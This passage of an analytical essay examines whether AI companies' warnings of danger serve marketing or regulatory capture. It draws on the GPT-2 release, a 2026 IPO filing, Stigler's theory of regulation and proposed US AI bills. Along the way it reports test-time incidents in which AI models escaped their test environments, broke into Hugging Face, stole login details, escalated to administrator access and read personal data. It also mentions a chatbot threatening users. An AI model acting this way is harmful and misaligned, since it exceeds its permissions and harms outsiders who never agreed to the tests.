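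Neither case shows that the public version of a model is likely to attack strangers during ordinary use. Anthropic searched a large collection of its test transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. UK AISI said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

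For now, the people most at risk are those near the places where companies and governments run powerful models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no part in the tests and no say in how they were run. Järviniemi and colleagues list further incidents involving models from Google and Meta, so the problem is not unique to one company's training. UK AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives a model internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions during tests.

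## Whether warnings of danger are marketing

People were already arguing in 2019 about whether warnings of danger were marketing. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but didn't publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, followed it with larger ones in May and August, and looked for misuse between releases. In November it published the full model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

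Sceptics cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm, because OpenAI treated the model as too dangerous to publish and then published it nine months later without any obvious disaster. Defenders answer that the delay did little harm, and that later models did write convincing spam and propaganda. OpenAI's reassuring finding about misuse mostly covered weaker versions, because it looked for misuse before it released the full model. Outside researchers working with OpenAI found that readers often judged GPT-2's text credible, and that someone could retrain the model to write extremist propaganda. GPT-2 therefore had some of the ability that worried OpenAI, even though few people seem to have misused it that year. The delay gained little time, because two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model by August.

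It is hard to say even in hindsight whether OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had no product to promote when it announced GPT-2, since it did not start selling access to its language models until 2020. But a month after the announcement it set up a company that could take money from investors, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, now runs Anthropic, and his warnings helped revive the argument in 2026.

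### Ten weeks in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post soon had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

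A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. The other was the intrusion into Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

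Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

Anthropic published the documents for its share sale on October 26, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* calls the sale the largest initial public offering in history and reports that the banks behind it collected $550 million in fees. During the ten weeks before the sale, Anthropic's staff and chief executive warned that AI might destroy civilisation.

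### The case that doom sells

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, gives the fullest version of the marketing argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He reasons that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Buyers may conclude that a technology this powerful can also handle routine work like office email. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaped AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

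The argument assumes that danger makes a product attractive. This is plausible for hacking, because a model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find the weaknesses before attackers do, so a warning about that capability also describes a useful feature. But Coxon and Amodei were mainly warning about models that escape control, which is a fault in a product. A company choosing software to run its accounts has no use for a model that attacks strangers or hides what it is doing.

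Serazio's own research also suggests that companies don't usually use danger to advertise AI. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies advertise that AI can organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. In at least one exception, Anthropic ran a commercial in July 2026 about asking "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) covered in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. The commercial is direct evidence that Anthropic has used the theme of danger to promote itself, although it probably promoted the company's trustworthiness more than the strength of its models.

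The argument's next premise is that AI companies need enormous amounts of money. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it sold its shares, and its operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. It could therefore have survived without the sale for a while. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it had. Future revenue can pay for some of that, but Anthropic still had good reason to want investors to believe in very powerful AI.

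If both premises are true, warnings may help sales, but that does not show that anyone gives them for that reason. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising, and that the risks can be real too. A firm that makes smoke alarms profits when people talk about house fires, but the fires are still a real danger. His argument is a reason to look for evidence beyond the company's word, not a reason to think that a particular warning is false.

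In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour also grants that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He uses the term "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, critics who repeat a company's most extravagant claims to attack them still spread the idea that the product is almost magically powerful.

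In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the journalist Karl Bode calls the extinction warnings completely unsubstantiated. He is less interested in whether they help sales than in how they distract the public from what he considers a worse problem, that American regulators no longer work. He treats the warnings as a claim that software will soon have human-level awareness. This weakens his criticism, because the warnings do not depend on that claim. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they were aware of anything. Bode also accepts that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that automated hacking has reached a frightening new scale and speed.

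### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the cynical explanations are "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

To support the first claim, Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He says more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

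Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the previous round of the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad ranged from 38% to 51%. Only about 15% of the people invited to that round took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Conference authors also include company employees. Alexander says that most of those surveyed were academics, but he doesn't compare the two groups' answers, which he would need to do to show that outsiders worry as much as insiders. Even so, the survey makes it very hard to believe that companies invented the fear to sell their products, since so many people with nothing to sell share it.

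Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now campaign about the danger and are two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Bengio but not of Hinton, who worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. If predicting doom were simply a way for AI executives to raise money, LeCun would have as much reason to do it as Amodei. But LeCun also has a product to promote, so he is no more disinterested than Amodei.

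The evidence about the past is better. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about them. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and according to Alexander, Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that organisations building AI would cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016.

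This makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fear for the share sale. But we can infer little about a specific forecast in 2026 from a general fear in 2013. Nobody was saying in 2013 that a swarm of agents might take over the internet by the following autumn. Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down, which he writes made little sense when others proposed it in 2023. He now has technical reasons for it, which are enough to explain the change. His long record cannot show whether the coming share sale affected when he spoke or what he emphasised.

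### Who joins these companies and who leaves

The people at an AI company are not a random sample of experts. Anthropic has always presented itself as concerned with safety, so it attracts people who already think that AI is dangerous. *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (Marcus, 2026) mentions reports that the company has sometimes asked applicants whether they could accept its stock falling to zero. The question may discourage people who mainly want to get rich, though an ambitious applicant can easily guess the answer the company wants.

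If Anthropic hires people who are already afraid of AI, then finding many frightened people there is good evidence that they are sincere but weak evidence that they learned something alarming at the company. It would be more informative if people who had joined without much concern became worried after seeing the unreleased models.

Departures are a skewed sample too, because researchers who resign in fear make headlines, and those who leave because the fears seem overblown have little reason to announce it. Alexander lists several people who left OpenAI or Anthropic and then warned the public, and says there are dozens more, but his list doesn't show what share of former employees agree with them.

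Some of the people who warn of danger have risked or given up equity, which is evidence that they are sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing $2 million in equity. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its stock. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

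Bode emphasizes those four months, but Coxon had worked at OpenAI before that. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives his total research experience at the two companies as three years. Coxon still owns OpenAI stock, so he has some financial interest. If the marketing argument is right, even accusing OpenAI of endangering humanity could make his stock more valuable. But someone who wanted to profit this way would be unlikely to have given up his Anthropic stock. Coxon also weakened his own story by telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that his complaint was about what the pressure to race would lead to.

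### Being sincere and being right

Much of this debate is about whether the people giving the warnings believe them. On the evidence above, Coxon and Amodei very probably do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees about Amodei, although he has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos and thinks Amodei's mostly proposes things that would benefit Anthropic. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

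A company can sell shares in its AI business and still be afraid of AI. Amodei argues that if careful companies did not build AI, authoritarian powers would have it instead. A person can honestly believe this, but the argument would justify almost any decision to carry on, so it is more useful to look at what Anthropic has given up. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale. It also refused to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

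Anthropic has promised much less about the pace of development. Mowshowitz concludes from its share documents that the company will admit the evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This policy may be sensible, since rivals could otherwise overtake it, but it means the central proposal of Amodei's essay has so far required little sacrifice from Anthropic.

Sincere people can still be wrong about the future, as the virologists were about the Active Site trial, and forecasts of extinction are much harder to check. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%, Hinton has said 10 to 50%, and Kokotajlo says about 80%. These people have similar information and no past cases to learn from, so the numbers are best read as how worried each of them is.

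Amodei's botnet forecast is better because it gives dates, March to September 2027. But he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet by then. The absence of a giant botnet would not prove him wrong, because agents might have the ability and never use it. Researchers would need to test the ability directly, for example by measuring how far agents can spread through a large simulated network with active defenses.

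What a model can do now is a separate question from whether the speaker is honest or the forecast is right. Khlaaf's complaint about missing error rates concerned what Mythos Preview could already do, and Anthropic could answer it with data. UK AISI could test the model on its own simulated networks without judging Amodei's character.

Seymour's main objection to the extinction warnings shows why it helps to separate evidence of what models can do from forecasts of harm. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so it cannot develop a will to survive and turn against people. If he is right, some forecasts of an AI takeover lose their support, but Hugging Face's login details were still stolen. Similarly, OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could write credible text but, as far as anyone could tell in 2019, too worried about how people would use it.

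### What investors and customers made of the warnings

Alexander's claim that the plot would be stupid depends on how warnings affect a company's fortunes. The best evidence comes from interviews in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026). Two days after Coxon's post, Peck asked investors and analysts whether talk of extinction bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No", and that the question did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that the focus was on revenue, and that a company wants this kind of attention while it is presenting itself to investors before going public.

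Peck also reports a more specific reason why danger might be good for business. If AI threatens companies and governments, they have to buy AI to defend themselves, which was previously optional. This argument applies only to threats that customers can defend against. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers may well buy an AI system to protect its network, but it cannot buy protection against human extinction.

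Other investors thought the talk could backfire. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some feared it would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures, such as a faulty update that damages customers' systems.

The opinions of these few people suggest that the warnings did not frighten investors away, but they do not show whether anyone paid more for Anthropic because of the warnings. The company's share price cannot show this either, because the shares were not on the stock market in September and the price since then reflects everything investors know about the business.

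Sales figures don't settle the question either. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. The September warnings came too late in the quarter to affect the total much. If he is right about the cause, customers choose models mainly by how well they work, and a company cannot make up for a weak model by issuing frightening warnings.

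### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

American law requires companies to tell investors about the risks before selling shares, and investors can sue over serious omissions. Anthropic's October filing is therefore useful evidence of how the company describes danger when either exaggerating it or leaving it out can cost the company money.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

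The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. The second-longest on Mills's list, at 50,400 words, belonged to the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to human survival. Lawyers include every risk they can think of because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue if the harm occurs. Anthropic also had to describe ordinary problems, such as losing key staff or paying for computing power it doesn't end up needing.

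The specific disclosures are more informative. According to Mills, they include the incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks. Disclosing such an incident only to impress investors would be strange, since it could also put off customers and invite lawsuits. Nolan quotes another awkward admission, that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

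The filing can also be read as reassurance. Mowshowitz, who thinks that AI may well kill everyone, complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. In his view, the company wanted to sound like a normal business and played the danger down "quite a lot". This counts against the marketing argument, because if Anthropic believed that talk of doom attracts capital, it should have been most dramatic when addressing investors.

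But Anthropic did use safety to present itself. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its owners' profits, and gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. In a letter to investors that Ortutay quotes, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". That sentence fits Serazio's description because it is both a warning and a boast. The founders also presented the share sale as a way to reduce the risks of AI, which makes buying the shares sound like a contribution to safety.

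Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could also cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a risk to national security after it refused the military's terms. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. The dispute shows that a public position on safety can lose a company one of the largest customers in the world, but it was about how the military may use AI, so it doesn't show how much warnings of extinction hurt a company's business.

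## Whether warnings of danger serve regulatory capture

A company that warns of danger can also benefit if legislators respond with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, because it then has fewer competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025. After Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by Anthropic's espionage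 report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun thought they wanted to get rid of open-source models.

Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic". In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he accepts that models are improving and that some dangerous events have happened, but he worries about who will write the rules. Atal Ahmadzai, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), expects the panic to produce regulation that protects existing power, in effect an alliance between large firms and the state. He adds that talk of AI "going rogue" treats a model as an independent agent and so hides the choices of the people who built and tested it.

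These critics want different things. Sacks wants fewer state laws and LeCun wants lawmakers to leave open-weight models alone, but a strict law that the companies disliked might satisfy Stoller. Since "capture" covers all of these complaints, it helps to ask which one a particular bill would bear out.

### Why an industry might want rules

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. People now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

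Stigler lists four things that an industry can get from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is often less attractive than it looks, because new firms arrive to share it, so an industry protects its gain by keeping rivals out. One of Stigler's examples of entry control is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

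Sacks's accusation is about entry, since he says the rules hurt start-ups. LeCun's is about substitutes, like the margarine that Stigler mentions butter producers wanting to suppress. A free open-weight model is a similar threat to a company that charges for access.

Stigler tested his theory on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and railways were losing short-distance freight to them. If railways influenced the limits, states with short rail journeys, where trucks competed hardest, should have had the strictest ones. For four-wheel trucks, Stigler estimated

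weight limit = 12.28 + 0.034 × farm trucks + 0.029 × rail haul + 0.26 × good roads,

with the limit in thousands of pounds, farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers, the average rail haul in miles, and good roads as a percentage of the state's highways. A state whose average haul was 100 miles longer therefore allowed trucks about 2,900 pounds more, other things being equal. The equation accounted for half of the variation between states.

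That pattern matches what railways wanted, but it doesn't show that they caused it. Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence. Both let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern about road damage would not explain that difference.

A useful safety rule can also favour large firms without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug testing, whose high costs established companies can bear much more easily than small innovators can. Suppose an AI law cost every developer $10 million a year. That would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its level in the third quarter of 2026, but 20% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million. Whether a law protects large companies therefore depends heavily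 on which companies it exempts.

### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a law from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this standard of proof is far too low, because almost any law benefits somebody. They would require three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong.
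2. A shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive for capture does not prove that capture happened. If a father is murdered days after a bitter argument with his son, the police should question the son, but the argument alone would not justify convicting him. Carpenter and Moss find the same weakness in a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because it would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof.

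Sacks and LeCun gave a motive and pointed to laws they found suspicious, which is a reason to investigate. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, since companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the regulation's benefits, but it still does more good than harm. So a critic who proves that a company influenced an AI law must still show that the law is worse than no law.

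Some industry influence may even be useful. *Regulatory capture and quality*, which uses a formal model of lobbying, finds that an industry can give officials more information when it has a chance of swaying them, so officials whom nobody can influence are not always best. AI companies know more about their models than any government does. Legislators can hardly write sensible rules without consulting these companies, but they can ask outside testers to check what the companies say.

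### Who would pay for the AI laws

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that large AI companies should have welcomed if they were using fear to shut out competitors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over severe harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

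LeCun's fear had some basis in this case. The threat of lawsuits is a bigger problem for the maker of an open-weight model than for a company that can monitor its users. But Meta, the most prominent American company releasing such models at the time, was one of the richest firms in the world, not a small competitor.

Partly because of the controversy, later state bills put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it.

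Sacks was right that Anthropic supported state regulation. But SB 53 puts most of its burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and it doesn't ban open-weight models or require permission to release them. Its $500 million revenue threshold could still hold back a growing company. In the invented example, a firm that had just reached the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, a much larger share than Anthropic would spend but probably not enough to keep the firm out of the market.

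In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It exempted smaller firms even more generously than California does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a "frontier developer", a condition the state laws don't have. ArcaMax reports that the duty to publish a safety framework began at $500 million.

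Stigler might have expected such exemptions. He observed that small firms have more political influence than their size would suggest. When the American government set oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use, and the largest 3.8%.

The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, and stronger proposals followed after a summer of incidents and resignations.

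| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish risk plans, admit outside auditors and report incidents, with duties that grow with size | Overridden on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Undergo outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Kept |
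| SAFE AI Act, draft | Meet government safety standards, admit government evaluators and pay for certain harms to third parties | Kept |

The sponsors of the July bill stressed that it would spare start-ups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the Republican Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies". The endorsements collected on Capitol Releases include one from Fathom, an organisation that wants independent verifiers to compete to check AI companies.

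Safety advocates had objected to the June draft because it would override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written". In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". Some members of the coalition exist to campaign about AI risk, but Consumer Reports and Common Cause do not. Pressure for stricter rules doesn't come only from companies that might profit from them.

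*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three latest proposals would all give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR should be watched most closely for capture, because its approval requirement resembles the airline licensing that Stigler described. A regulator that knows the established companies well might approve their models quickly and keep newcomers waiting. It might also hesitate to approve open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. That hesitation could prevent their release even without an explicit ban, which is the outcome LeCun fears.

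Critics could also point out that OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), MONITOR's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". This is evidence of a motive and of friendly relations, but it doesn't show that any company shaped the licensing rule.

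A corporate plot would be unlikely to produce the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. Ahmadzai worries that developers will escape responsibility by blaming a rogue machine, and the Act would make that much harder. Like Stoller, Jacobs complains that "companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

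Lobbying money is hard to connect to any of these bills because companies report what they spend in Washington only as a quarterly total, with a list of the bills they discussed but no breakdown by bill. Reports covering December 2026 are not due until January.

Political donations give a better idea of what companies want. Leading the Future, which prefers one light national standard to varying state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI rules. These early donations are not totals for the 2026 elections, but they show that AI money went to both sides, and that the larger of these two sums went to the side that wanted lighter rules.

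### Testing Anthropic's own bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the July version of FRONTIER. The draft is the best test of the charge that industry is writing the rules, because Anthropic is known to have written it.

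On one reasonable account, the public interest is served when someone independent of a developer can recognise a model likely to cause severe harm and stop its release, without holding up safe models for long. This account would fail if, for example, governments routinely used that power to punish companies they disliked.

Anthropic's draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves without meeting any standards. Bullock warned that the evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft did not require the court to consider the harm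 of leaving the model available.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set its own standards for evaluators or for safe models. But Hashim thinks the draft improved on FRONTIER in its rules for security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

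On balance, the draft serves the public interest, on this account, less well than FRONTIER did. But it was only a proposal, and policy did not move towards it, so Carpenter and Moss's second condition is not met. The December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and two of them would restrain companies more than the July bill.

Anthropic wrote the draft and gave it to lawmakers, but its intent is less clear. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic had reason to worry, because the government had designated it a national security risk after a dispute over military use of its models. It could want a court to check such a government and still care about the public, though that check would also help its business of selling models. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was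 "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The leaked draft is therefore good evidence that Anthropic tried to influence the rules in its own favour, but it does not prove capture. It also counts against Sacks's version of the charge and fits Stoller's worry much better. A company that spread fear to burden its competitors would have drafted a stricter bill, whereas this one would have helped every large developer.

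Warnings about AI influence policy. Bullock writes that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April was followed by a remarkable change in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing such risks. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, one of its sponsors cited the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment, made public two days earlier. But that escape embarrassed OpenAI, and independent evidence supported both the break-in and much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos. A law that responds to a real danger is not regulatory capture just because a company mentioned the danger first.

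### Using doubt to avoid rules

An industry can also capture policy by weakening or preventing rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They suspect this form has been more common in recent decades. One method is to have the national government override stricter local laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

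In 2025 Republicans in the Senate tried something similar for AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which a committee rewrote so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money. The Senate removed the plan that July by 99 votes to 1. As with Anthropic's draft, an unsuccessful attempt is not capture. Anyone alleging capture would also have to show what companies did to bring the plan about.

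Companies can also delay rules by insisting that nobody yet knows enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the debate about AI with earlier ones about tobacco, acid rain and climate change, in which industries promoted doubt to put off regulation. It presents similar-sounding quotations from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic writing in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and invites readers to guess who said what.

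That resemblance is weak evidence, because people ask for more research both when they want to delay and when the research is poor. Casper and colleagues point out, more specifically, that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, did not disclose that five of them had ties to AI or technology companies. Its publishers later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard they show only a motive. Critics who reject Sacks's argument because it shows only a motive cannot use the same argument here.

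Companies also control much of the evidence that they say is missing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers in their products, because the documents can later help someone sue the firm. Legislators who wait for such companies to volunteer proof of harm may not get it for a long time.

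### How much evidence a law should wait for

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. The researchers argue that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process regulation produces evidence. They propose fifteen process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

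Bommasani and his co-authors hold that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This principle is narrower than its critics suggest, because it does not obviously rule out registration or incident reports. The main disagreement is about how committal such measures are. For example, if a company may not release a model until an outside assessor has finished, a slow assessor can delay the release as effectively as a ban. Rules can also be hard to remove once large firms have paid to comply, because those firms may then want to keep a cost that hinders newcomers.

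Casper and colleagues reply that the burdens are light and that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. That is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, but not for a small company that has promised nothing. Exempting small companies would solve this problem, but a small or cheap model may be dangerous too. Newsom gave that as one reason for vetoing SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models. A legislator has to accept some risk of protecting large companies from competition or some risk of missing a dangerous model.

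The evidence has also changed since 2024, when the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. For hacking, a victim has now documented an intrusion and governments have confirmed several attacks, which is enough to justify firm rules on how companies isolate powerful models during tests. For biological weapons, the largest laboratory trial found no detectable benefit to novices, though it could have missed a moderate one.

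Weak evidence of a very large harm can still justify a cheap rule. A rule is worth adopting if

probability of the harm × share of it that the rule prevents × size of the harm > cost of the rule.

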